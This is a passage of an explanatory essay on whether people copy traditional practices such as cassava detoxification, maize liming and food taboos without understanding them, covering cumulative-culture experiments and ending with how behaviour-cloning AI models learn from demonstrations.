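### Is it faith or flavour?

Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin suspect that food quality also explains why Tukanoans keep to their recipe. They accept that a culture can pass down techniques that no individual would easily invent, but they object to Henrich's further claim that people follow such techniques on faith.

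They argue that most of the hard work has noticeable benefits, because it makes the cassava less bitter and prevents immediate illness. Only the wait of a few days, which removes the last of the cyanide, seems to require faith, so they asked Dufour whether waiting changed the taste. She replied that fermentation gives the bread a more sourdough-like flavour and a better texture, which people prefer, and that they often comment on how well a woman makes her bread. She added that the wait takes time but no effort. A cook can therefore choose to wait because it makes better bread, without relying on faith in her ancestors.

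Mercier and Morin say the wait comes after boiling. In Henrich's account, the women boil only the liquid, so it is less clear that the starch and fibre have already lost their bitterness when the wait begins. The mistake does not affect Dufour's point, which was about the bread.

A more serious difficulty is that people learn to like the food they grow up with. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have kept the waiting step out of conformity and come to like the bread it produces. They suggest giving fermented and unfermented cassava bread to people from various cultures. If people who had never eaten cassava bread also preferred the fermented kind, its taste could explain why the step first caught on.

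Henrich could answer Dufour with an example from his own chapter. Chilli peppers burn, and babies reject them, but children in the Mexican highlands gradually learn to enjoy them because they want to be like people they admire. In the same way, a preference for sour bread could be part of the tradition and help to preserve it. Henrich could accept everything Dufour said and still maintain that culture leads people to a safe meal without their learning from it why the meal is safe.

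This reply defends only part of Henrich's argument. According to Clarke and Heyes's review of the book, his view is that the products of culture work without our needing to know how or why. The taste explanation is compatible with that, because a woman who waits for better bread may have no idea that waiting removes cyanide. But Henrich also says that people trust inherited practices over their own intuitions and experience. If the woman likes the bread, her own experience already gives her a reason to wait.

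Henrich later returned to the issue of understanding in *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on bow-making among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Harris (2021) found in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* that skilled bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow's design but not others. Henrich takes this as a sign that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Mercier and Morin could agree, since partial understanding is very different from blind trust.

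Some evidence suggests that people neglect a safety step when they can neither taste its benefit nor see what it prevents. Health workers in Africa have taught villagers the wetting method, in which a cook dampens cassava flour and leaves it to stand so that cyanide can escape. According to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, 30–40% of households adopted it in two villages in Mozambique, and fewer in a third, compared with 68–94% in the DRC. In Mozambique, konzo comes with drought, so villagers see few or no new cases in a normal year, whereas new cases appear every year in the part of the DRC where the method spread. The countries differ in other ways too, but seeing a neighbour whom konzo has left unable to walk seems to persuade people more than a health worker's explanation does.

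### Maize without lime

The danger with maize is vitamin deficiency. In Mexico and Central America, cooks traditionally boil dried kernels with lime (calcium hydroxide, made from burnt limestone or shells), steep them, rinse them and grind them into dough. Some peoples further north used wood ash, which is also alkaline.

Maize contains niacin, a B vitamin, but most of it is bound to larger molecules that people cannot digest. Alkaline cooking breaks those bonds and frees the niacin. The body can also make about 1 mg of niacin from 60 mg of tryptophan, a component of protein, but maize has little tryptophan. Someone who eats almost nothing but untreated maize is therefore short of both and can develop pellagra, a disease that causes a rash on skin exposed to the sun, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death.

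Henrich includes maize among the foods that people must prepare by copying every step, without relying much on their own causal reasoning. But lime has effects that any cook can see. It loosens the tough hulls, makes the kernels easier to grind by hand and produces a dough that holds together as a tortilla. A cook who left it out would notice the same day. As in the taste explanation for cassava bread, people could keep using lime for the sake of the dough without knowing about its effect on nutrition.

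Spanish ships brought maize to Europe after 1492, but Europeans did not widely adopt the lime treatment. One likely reason is that European mills could grind dry kernels, so farmers had no obvious need to soften them. By the eighteenth century, many poor families in northern Spain and northern Italy lived largely on maize. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra among peasants in Asturias in 1735, and an Italian government survey in 1881 counted about 100,000 cases.

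Pellagra became an epidemic in the southern United States early in the twentieth century. A common estimate is three million cases and 100,000 deaths between 1906 and 1940. Native Americans in the region used the treatment, cooking maize with ash, and settlers had learned from them to make hominy by softening kernels in an alkaline solution. But poor families mostly ate ordinary cornmeal, and industrial mills had begun to remove the germ, which took away more of the nutrients.

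Many doctors thought pellagra was infectious. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service doubted this, because patients in asylums and children in orphanages got it while the staff did not. In 1914 he arranged for two orphanages in Mississippi to serve more milk, eggs, meat and beans, and the disease almost disappeared from both. The next year he fed 11 volunteers at a Mississippi prison farm mainly maize, other refined starches and syrup. Six developed signs of pellagra within about six months.

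In the orphanages, better food prevented pellagra without lime. Untreated maize is dangerous mainly to people who eat little else, and many southern sharecroppers and mill workers lived on cornmeal, pork fat and molasses. They were poor, and landowners often wanted cotton on land that could have grown food. Lime is probably not the only reason Mexican farmers escaped the disease, since they also ate beans.

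Researchers did not identify niacin as the nutrient missing in pellagra until 1937. Before that, neither the cooks who used lime nor the doctors who treated the disease could have explained what the lime did for nutrition.

### Burke, Wills and King

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) notes that Henrich tells many stories of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. One of the best known involves nardoo, an Australian water fern whose hard spore cases Aboriginal people ground into flour.

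In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, on their way back from the north coast. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them fish and nardoo cakes. Later the men gathered and ground nardoo themselves. They ate a lot of it but grew steadily weaker. Wills wrote that he enjoyed it but that it seemed to give them no nourishment. Burke and Wills died. King turned to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive until Europeans arrived months later, according to the economist Tim Harford, quoted in Thingfinder (2019).

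In 1994 John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that nardoo had poisoned the explorers. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1), and severe thiamine deficiency causes weakness, wasting and heart failure. On this account, the Yandruwandha stayed healthy because of how they prepared nardoo, which reportedly included roasting the spore cases and mixing the flour with plenty of water. The explorers had copied the grinding but not the full preparation.

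The explanation is plausible, but no medical examination confirmed it. The men had spent months on short rations and hard travel, so they may have lacked thiamine before they depended on nardoo. Scurvy or starvation could also explain much of their weakness. The Yandruwandha gave King fish and other food as well as nardoo, so the way they prepared the nardoo may not explain his recovery.

The story is also weak evidence about whether the Yandruwandha knew why their processing worked. The explorers plainly did not understand nardoo, but they were newcomers who had seen only part of the process. The usual versions of the story do not include the Yandruwandha's own explanation of what each step was for.

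### Fish that pregnant women avoid

In a study published in 2010, Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich asked villagers on Yasawa Island, Fiji, why women there avoid certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding. These include sharks, moray eels and other species that can carry ciguatera toxins. The toxins come from microscopic algae on reefs and build up in larger animals along the food chain, and cooking does not destroy them.

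According to *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, the study shows that the taboos single out the most toxic marine species. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* reports that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30%.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich reports that the women largely agreed on what to avoid but not on why. Many said they did not know or seemed to find the question odd, and others said it was the custom. Some said a baby would have rough skin if its mother ate shark, or smelly joints if she ate moray eel. The women had no shared explanation based on poison.

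People on other islands give similar reasons. *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* quotes a health official who said that pregnant women avoid octopus because the baby would be bald. In Komodo District, Indonesia, a woman said that eating white snapper while breastfeeding causes a white growth in the baby's mouth, according to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*. In both cases, the supposed harm resembles the animal's appearance. People could easily have invented such reasons later to justify an existing rule. The women in Komodo learned the taboos from their mothers, and people said that a woman who broke one was disobeying her mother, so the taboo is a norm as well as a belief about health.

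Fijian women may know more about poisonous fish than their interview answers suggest. Ciguatera usually makes people ill within hours or a day, so villagers are much more likely to connect it with a meal than they are slow cyanide poisoning. A woman may know that moray eel can make people sick and still talk about smelly joints when asked why pregnant women should avoid it. As with the five-year-olds who could not explain the extra step on a puzzle box, people's failure to state a reason is only indirect evidence of what they believe.

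Fiji is also a favourable example, because a woman there who trusts what her elders tell her about food may avoid a poisonous eel. In the Eastern Cape of South Africa, women who trust such advice may go without fish that would have done them good. Some women there avoid fish, potatoes and peaches during pregnancy, and *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs* reports no established link between these foods and the harms the women fear. *Food taboo practices* cites evidence from Asia and Africa that such taboos leave mothers and unborn babies undernourished. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a meta-analysis, finds that most pregnancy taboos in farming societies aim to prevent large babies and difficult births rather than to avoid toxins.

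## Whether a practice can improve without being understood

Trusting inherited food rules is a sound general policy only if traditions tend to improve, even when nobody knows why they work. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that traditions can improve in this way. On their account, people build up complex technology through many small changes, which they keep or drop according to the results. The argument has three premises:

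1. People perform the same practice in slightly different ways.
2. They keep or copy the versions that work better more often than the ones that work worse.
3. They copy accurately enough to hold on to one gain until the next comes along.

If all three are true, the practice improves over generations without anyone understanding it. Researchers call this cumulative culture when the result is better than anything one person could have invented.

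Practices vary because people forget steps, improvise and run out of ingredients. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* points out that changes to a practice can improve it, make it worse or have no effect. Variation alone therefore doesn't reliably improve a practice. The improvement has to come from people's preference for what works, so they must be able to see which version works better, though they don't need to know why. A cook can compare two kinds of maize dough in an afternoon, but can't compare two ways of removing cyanide that quickly if the harm takes years to appear.

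People keep improvements when they can see the results. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments in which Caldwell and Millen replaced the members of small groups one at a time. The groups' later paper aeroplanes flew further and their later spaghetti towers were taller, although a different person made each one and had no more time than the others.

The process can be very slow, however. Suppose learners choose the better of two versions *w* times as readily as the worse one. Each round of copying then multiplies the ratio of people using the better version to people using the worse one by *w*. The better version needs about 23 rounds to go from 1% of the population to 99% if *w* is 1.5, and about 188 if *w* is 1.05. At one round per 25-year generation, 188 rounds take 4,700 years, nearly half the time since people domesticated cassava.

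### The price of leaving a step out

A learner who inherits a practice cannot wait thousands of years to find out which steps matter. She can use the earlier rule and copy a step whenever the expected loss from leaving it out (*p* × *L*) exceeds the effort (*c*).

Suppose a step has a 5% chance of mattering, skipping it would lose the learner 1,000 if it does matter, and performing it takes effort worth 10. The expected loss from skipping it is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, five times the effort, so she should copy the step even though it is 95% likely to be useless. She should skip it only if she thinks it has less than a 1% chance of mattering (10 ÷ 1,000).

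An easy, safe test changes this. If the test is fully reliable, the learner has a 95% chance of finding out that she can save the effort of 10, so the test is worth up to 9.5 to her even if she uses the recipe only once. The more often she will use the recipe, the more the test is worth.

She could also test the step by leaving it out once. Copying the step 100 times costs 1,000. Leaving it out the first time and restoring it only if something goes wrong costs 99.5 on average: an expected loss of 50, plus 49.5 for the small chance that she has to do the step the other 99 times. With these numbers, the test is worthwhile for anyone who will use the recipe at least six times, provided that a failure shows up at once and is survivable.

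Most tests in a kitchen are less reliable. Suppose the learner runs a test that would detect a needed step only half the time, and it detects nothing. The probability that the step matters falls from 5% to about 2.6%. The expected loss from skipping it is still 26, so she should keep copying. She would be justified in dropping the step only if the test caught at least about 81% of needed steps. Henrich's imaginary mother runs one of these weaker tests when she tastes her cassava and finds no bitterness.

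The rule has a weakness, because a large enough *L* can justify almost anything. If an elder says that the whole village will die unless everyone walks around the well three times, even a tiny *p* makes the walk worthwhile. The rule also assumes that the step does no harm. If it causes a loss *H* with probability *h*, the learner should copy it only when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *H*

In the example, if the step is as likely to cause a loss of 1,000 as to prevent one, the two risks cancel out, and the effort involved makes the step not worth copying. A learner who considers only the danger of leaving steps out will pick up harmful habits as readily as useful ones.

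### How accurate copying has to be

Small copying errors add up over a long recipe. If a learner has a 95% chance of copying each step correctly, the chance of copying a whole ten-step recipe correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. After five people have learned the recipe, each from the one before, it is intact about 8% of the time at 95% accuracy and about 60% of the time at 99%.

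A preference for what works can make up for some of these losses. Suppose learners are *w* times as likely to choose a teacher with the full recipe as one with a damaged recipe, and a fraction *F* of those who choose the full recipe learn it intact. If nobody ever rediscovers a lost step, the full recipe survives in the long run only when

*w* × *F* > 1

and the share of people who have it settles at (*wF* − 1) ÷ (*w* − 1). If learners are twice as likely to choose a teacher with the full recipe, about 20% of people end up with it at 95% accuracy per step, compared with about 81% at 99%. If they are only 1.5 times as likely to choose such a teacher, the recipe disappears at 95% accuracy, because 1.5 × 0.6 is less than 1.

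*The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* describes the "ratcheting" hypothesis, that accurate copying preserves a practice between innovations. This hypothesis has led many researchers to study overimitation, since a child who copies everything also preserves steps she can't judge. But perfect copying would prevent improvement, because there would be no new versions to choose from.

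Learners can also achieve high accuracy without copying any one person exactly. Suppose a learner watches three people who each get a step right 95% of the time, and does what at least two of them do. She will get that step right about 99.3% of the time, and all the steps of a ten-step practice right about 93% of the time. These figures assume the three make mistakes independently, which is less likely if they all learned from the same person.

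Understanding can help in a similar way. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) describes people using their reasoning about physical objects to pick out the relevant part of what they have seen and reject the rest. Someone who knows what a step is for can notice when a teacher has forgotten it. The arithmetic above shows that a long recipe needs accurate transmission, but not that the accuracy must come from blind copying.

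### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a device could improve while its makers' understanding stayed the same. Their device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a sliding weight that could be set in 12 positions, which made 20,736 possible arrangements. Participants chose an arrangement on a computer, and an experimenter set up the wheel and released it. Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel roll as fast as possible.

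The wheel's moment of inertia and centre of mass determine its speed. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Weights further out at the top and on the downhill side move the centre of mass off the axle, which gives the wheel a better start. The fastest wheels balance the two effects.

The 140 participants, mostly students, worked in chains of five. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Participants earned money for their own wheels and for the next person's. After building, each participant looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

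In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and that maximum. The average score on the ten questions was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing would give about 3.3.

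The result for understanding is less certain than these averages suggest. Derex and colleagues estimated a change of −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25. A gain of 0.25 would add up to a whole point by the fifth generation, so the experiment did not rule out a modest improvement. But the scores showed no improvement comparable to that of the wheels, which had become nearly as fast as they could be.

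In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, although the theories could have helped by letting a person who had worked out what mattered tell the next one. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, while 15 received one that covered only inertia, 17 only the centre of mass, and 18 neither.

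Inheriting a theory narrowed the range of wheels people tried. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They later scored better on questions about inertia, but worse on questions about the centre of mass, than people without a theory. Those who had read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The gaps in their knowledge probably came from trying only one kind of wheel, since people without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap as the first group.

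With two properties, knowing more about one roughly made up for knowing less about the other. Derex and colleagues suggest that a partial theory would do more damage for a device with many interacting properties, because people would overlook most of the properties that matter. The experiment did not test this, but it does show that passing on an incomplete reason along with a practice need not help.

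### Whether the test missed what people learned

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the questions had hidden a real gain in understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of why they repeated the experiment, explains that "no difference" was never the right answer. A participant who expected the three answers to be correct equally often might choose "no difference" about a third of the time and lose those points regardless of what she knew about wheels.

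Researchers in Lyon built their own copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests with 24 questions each, leaving out the "no difference" option. They also tested people who had never used the wheel. Understanding rose over the generations along with speed, and people who had built wheels understood them better than those who had not.

The Lyon result is good evidence that people learned something about the wheel, but it does not show that this knowledge made the wheels faster. Participants took the tests after building. Those late in a chain had started from fast wheels and watched them roll, so they may have understood more because the wheels were better.

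A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They also left out the "no difference" option, and scores on the ten questions rose only slightly. Including that unusable option is therefore probably not the whole reason Derex and colleagues found no gain.

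Högberg and colleagues blame the test. Participants practise building wheels, but in the test they compare pairs of finished ones. In Gothenburg, people's test scores were unrelated to the speed of their wheels, but those who wrote better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues graded the theories from 0 to 4, and the grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations.

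All the Gothenburg chains passed on their theories, however, so a person could write a good one by copying most of it from the person before. Better theories might therefore have accumulated as faster wheels did, with each person understanding only part of what they wrote. Theory quality fell in the fifth generation, whose members knew nobody would read their theories. Högberg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the grade measures effort as well as understanding.

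Olivier Morin, who also questioned Henrich's account of cassava, called the 2019 experiment "very clever and flawlessly executed" in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but objected that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. Participants avoided arrangements that would make the wheel both slow to start and slow to spin, rather than trying arrangements at random. Derex and colleagues had noticed this too and thought it had certainly sped up the improvement.

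The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd (2020) reply to an earlier article by Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud that they had claimed only that a technology can improve without its users' understanding improving, not that reasoning plays no role. The 2019 experiment supports that claim if one accepts its test. It could not show how well the chains would have done with no understanding at all, because every participant began with some idea of how wheels behave.

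### Taking the causes out of the task

An experimenter has to remove reasoning to find out how much it contributes. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, reports two experiments that did this with a computer version of the wheel. Each had 450 people, again in chains of five.

A third of the people in each experiment saw the wheel and watched it roll. Another third saw only four sliders and a payoff. The sliders worked exactly like the weights, so people could find patterns, but they could not use what they knew about wheels. For the final third, the computer randomly shuffled the payoffs among the arrangements. Each arrangement always gave the same payoff, but there was no pattern to find, so the best anyone could do was try an arrangement and keep it if its payoff was high.

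The table gives the average rise in payoff per generation, in pence.

| Version of the task | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled payoffs, nothing to understand | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Sliders that worked like the wheel | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Visible wheel | 1.23 | 0.74 |

Payoffs rose in all three versions, including the one in which understanding was impossible. But people earned more at the sliders when there was a pattern to find, about 11 pence more in the first experiment and 4 pence more in the second. Seeing the actual wheel did not raise earnings further.

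Part of the 11 pence was luck. On their first attempts, people liked to set all four sliders to the same position. When the sliders worked like the wheel, these balanced settings always rolled and paid 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.4 for unbalanced ones, so a preference for tidy settings could look like understanding. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed the advantage of balanced settings by making the weights unequal and rewarding the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The 4 pence that remained is better evidence that reasoning helped.

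The advantage came mostly from the first three generations. In the second experiment, the best arrangements lay close to ones that would not roll and paid nothing, so careful searching became riskier as people improved. Saral and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is beneficial but dispensable, which is the distinction Derex and Boyd had in mind.

In this experiment, though, people achieve something quite modest without understanding. A chain of five people with five attempts each makes 25 attempts, and one patient person could make 25 attempts alone and keep the best. The results with shuffled payoffs show that people can keep a lucky find, but not that they can arrive at a technology too complex for any one of them to invent alone.

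The computer also showed each participant an exact payoff right after each attempt, which made it easy to keep the better arrangement. The women in Bandundu had no such figure for the cyanide in their flour. The wheel experiments all show how well people can select a better version when they can immediately see which one is better.

### Bow makers and new principles

A bow is a harder problem than the wheel because its parts interact in more ways. Saral and colleagues give the example of a bowyer who adjusts the string to make arrows fly faster but also makes the bow vibrate more and ends up with a worse weapon.

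The Hadza depend on such a technology, the bow. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled Hadza bow makers about the trade-offs in making one, and compared their answers with the results of engineering research and experiments. The bow makers were right about some trade-offs and not others, which suggests that people can make a good bow without fully understanding it.

The interviews cannot show how the bow came about. A bow maker today may follow a design whose inventor understood it better than he does, just as someone can assemble a radio from a diagram. The interviews may also underestimate what bow makers know, because someone who has shaped bows for years can feel when a limb is too stiff but may not be able to put that knowledge into words.

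Whether a practice is understood also depends on what counts as understanding. The Past's *Technological evolution* reports reactions to a January 2026 paper on early hunters in southern Africa who used poisoned arrows. Högberg called the use of bows and arrow poison a clear sign of advanced thinking that requires an understanding of cause and effect. A hunter surely had to know that the poison killed animals, but he did not need to know how it killed them or which steps in preparing it were essential. Derex and colleagues had warned in 2019 against treating complex tools as proof of sophisticated reasoning, and their warning applies more to this further knowledge than to knowing that the poison kills.

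Reasoning probably matters most when people invent something that works in a new way. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* compares the bow with the spear-thrower, a stick that lengthens the hunter's arm. Both use leverage, but the bow also stores energy in bent wood. Repeatedly adjusting the length of a spear-thrower will improve it but won't produce a bow. Participants in the wheel experiments couldn't make a comparable leap because they could only move four weights along four spokes. Högberg and colleagues likewise write that an experiment without room for invention cannot test for it.

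People have more room to reason about causes in tasks where they make an object from scratch. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that participants made baskets and improved them, which it presents as a sign that such reasoning was important. It adds that people can often work out how to make a simple tool by examining the finished object, but that this becomes less plausible as the process becomes more opaque. Derex and Boyd think laboratory tasks exaggerate what such reasoning can achieve, because participants can study a simple object undisturbed. Someone in the Arctic needs warm clothes and harpoons as well as a kayak, and has no time to work out alone how to make each of them.

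### Copying people who have the same evidence

Copying can also help people who could, in principle, work everything out for themselves. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with 606 participants. A computer chose one of two urns, one with six red balls and four green, the other with six green and four red. In each of 20 rounds, participants guessed which urn it had chosen, then saw a ball drawn from that urn and put back. At the end they received $20 if a randomly chosen guess was right and $5 if it was wrong.

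In the main comparison, participants in groups of eight saw every ball that anyone in the group had drawn. In some groups, they also saw one another's past guesses. The guesses added no information, because everyone already had all the evidence on the screen. A perfect reasoner would count the balls and ignore the guesses.

The participants who saw the guesses were nevertheless right about 5% more often. The benefit was clearest when the balls were split almost evenly between the colours. Participants then made the best guess 79% of the time if they could see other people's guesses and 73% of the time if they could not. When one colour was well ahead, they paid almost no attention to other people's guesses.

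People miscount or lose patience with a long list of balls, but their neighbours make different mistakes, so looking at the neighbours' guesses is an easy way to correct one's own. The comparison is slightly flawed because only 82 people took part without seeing the guesses, all of them online, whereas half the sessions with guesses were in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and online sessions of the same kind, so the difference in setting probably does not explain the result.

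These participants knew what the guesses were about and could check them against the evidence, so none of them copied an unexplained practice. Copying worked partly because enough people kept looking at the balls. As Agranov and colleagues note, if everyone only imitated, the evidence would not influence anyone's guesses.

Other experiments show how copying can fail. Agranov and colleagues describe one by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time guessed after seeing earlier guesses. Participants treated the earlier guesses as independent, although many of the earlier guessers had copied the same people. On average, participants would have done much better if they had ignored those guesses. In another experiment, pairs did not gain significantly from seeing each other's guesses.

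Sensible copying can even make a mistake permanent. Suppose people take turns guessing whether an urn holds mostly red or mostly green balls. Each person sees all the earlier guesses and one ball from the urn, which matches the majority colour 60% of the time. If the first two people guess red, the third should guess red even if her own ball is green, because two red balls outweigh one green one. Her guess then adds no evidence, so everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two effectively start again. About 31% of such lines therefore settle on the wrong colour, however many people join.

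### Useless and harmful practices that last

A practice can therefore be old and popular without being good. Even if people copied only what worked, useless steps would survive whenever they took little effort. Someone who wants to hunt as well as the best hunter cannot tell whether that hunter owes his success to his arrows, his patience or the song he sings beforehand. Under the copying rule, the song is worth learning because it takes a minute and might matter. People who copy the hunter because he is successful then spread the song along with the arrows.

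Harmful practices should disappear faster, but only if people can see the harm. Suppose two families prepare the same food differently, and the safer method makes a family ill in 5% of years and the riskier method in 10%. In 86% of years, both families stay well or both fall ill, so a neighbour who compares them can't tell which method is safer. In about a third of the remaining years, the family using the safer method is the one that falls ill. Over many years, a neighbour who copies whichever family did better will tend towards the safer method, but will often switch to the riskier one.

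Some harmful practices last even though the harm is obvious. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years, breaking the bones and leaving many women barely able to walk. Parents could see the pain from the first days, but many bound the feet anyway because they expected a girl with natural feet to have trouble finding a husband. Once most families in a community expect a practice of one another, a family that stops alone faces a penalty, as the puppets did when children scolded them for skipping a useless step. Each family may be making its best choice given what the others do, even though everyone would be better off if they all stopped together.

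People can also keep a bad practice because they have a theory that justifies it. For about two thousand years, European doctors bled patients with fevers and many other illnesses because they believed illness came from an imbalance among the body's fluids. Most patients with minor illnesses recovered whatever the doctor did, so bleeding seemed to work. When a patient died, the doctor could say he had started too late or taken too little blood. Doctors used the theory to adjust the bleeding, and it gave them little reason to try doing without it, much as a theory about inertia kept people from trying unbalanced wheels.

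In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis recorded the outcomes of 77 patients with pneumonia. Doctors had bled 41 of them in the first four days of the illness, and 18 of those died (44%). Of the 36 bled later, 9 died (25%). With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance by the usual modern standard, and there was no group of patients who had not been bled. Louis concluded that bleeding did much less good than doctors believed, but he continued to recommend it for severe cases.

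## What a model can learn from demonstrations alone

A model that learns only from demonstrations has data on what the demonstrator did in each situation, but nothing in its training checks whether the action worked. A doctor who copied the practice of bleeding patients had more evidence, because he could at least see which of them died.

Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as learning which action goes with which situation, without modelling the reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the task went, so a robot trained this way has no representation of what its actions are for.

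### Matching the demonstrator

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. In practice, developers minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = average of −ln *q*(action given situation)

Here *q* is the probability the student assigns to the demonstrator's action. The loss is 0 if the student was certain of that action and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) states the same objective for language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

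Suppose a teacher opens a puzzle box many times. In 90% of the demonstrations she taps the lid first, and in the other 10% she opens it directly. The tap does nothing, and the prize comes out every time. If the student taps with probability *q*, its average loss is

−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)

| How often the student taps | Loss (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | How often it gets the prize |
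|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.083 | always |
| 50% | 0.693 | always |
| 90% | 0.325 | always |
| 99% | 0.470 | always |

The slope of the loss is −0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.9, so the best-fitting student taps exactly as often as the teacher. The student that taps 10% of the time does less work for the same prize, but its loss is more than six times as high. This objective includes none of the quantities in the earlier copying rule: the chance that a step matters, the loss from skipping it, and the effort.

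Suppose a different student learns by trying the box. It gets 10 points for the prize and loses 1 point for each step. Opening the lid directly earns 9, and tapping first earns 8. A student that taps with probability *q* earns 9 − *q* on average, so its best policy is never to tap. This is true for any penalty per step, however small. With no penalty, tapping doesn't change the score, so the student may tap or not.

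A student that learns from reward is not always better than one that clones demonstrations. If the task were preparing cassava and the reward measured only taste and same-day illness, the reward-trained student would drop any slow step that removed the last of the cyanide without improving the taste. The cloning student would keep the step only because the cook performed it.

Real models come reasonably close to the demonstrators' frequencies when they have enough data. Skobelev and colleagues trained four language models on people's answers to three social surveys, and measured how often two independent answers to the same question coincided. Before this training, answers from three of the four models coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. However, this measures only variety, which can match even when behaviour differs.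 If a teacher taps in 90% of turns at the box and a student taps in 10%, two independent turns coincide 82% of the time for each of them.

A model's behavior also depends on how developers run it. If the software always selects the most probable action, a student that has learned the 90% figure perfectly will tap every time.

When a demonstration includes a reasoning trace, *HEAL* (2026) sums the loss over every token in the trace and the answer, so a pointless check counts toward the loss just as a necessary calculation does.

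### One tap, two reasons

Suppose the tap has a purpose: the lids stick, and the teacher taps to loosen them. A student could fit her demonstrations with the rule "tap every box" or with the rule "tap if the lid is stuck". If every lid in the training data was stuck, both rules give the same probabilities in every example and therefore the same loss. Adding more stuck lids would not help distinguish the rules, but a few loose ones would, because the teacher would open those boxes without tapping.

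Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, review experiments in which a monkey or ape must push food out of a clear tube with a stick while avoiding a trap. An animal that succeeds may understand the trap or may have learned a rule about which end of the tube is further from the food. Researchers can tell which only by changing the tube. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost at once in new arrangements, but other researchers dispute that this shows understanding.

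When two rules fit the data equally well, the data alone don't determine which one the student learns. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives an example with two training sentences. In one, the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", and in the other, the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat". The sentences differ in three places before the last word ("word" or "token", "dog" or "cat", "German" or "French"), so they don't show which difference accounts for the change from "Hund" to "chat". The paper argues that such cases require a mechanism that favours simple models. But favouring simplicity does not guarantee that the student learns the right reason, since "tap every box" is a simpler rule than "tap if the lid is stuck".

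Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, show how much can depend on such preferences. They trained simulated robot arms on an endless supply of fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data could not be the problem. The robots received the same information in four versions that differed only in scale, such as one with the position coordinates multiplied by 10. Robots trained on the four versions had almost identical losses but substantially different success rates. Park and Levine are fairly confident that the scaling changed how the robots acted in situations outside the demonstrations. On one task, they checked this by computing what the demonstrator would have done in the situations the robots reached. The robots' errors in those situations tracked their success better than the usual measures did.

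### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake. An identical model trained with the dashboard covered would have to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian in front of the car, and would drive better despite having less information.

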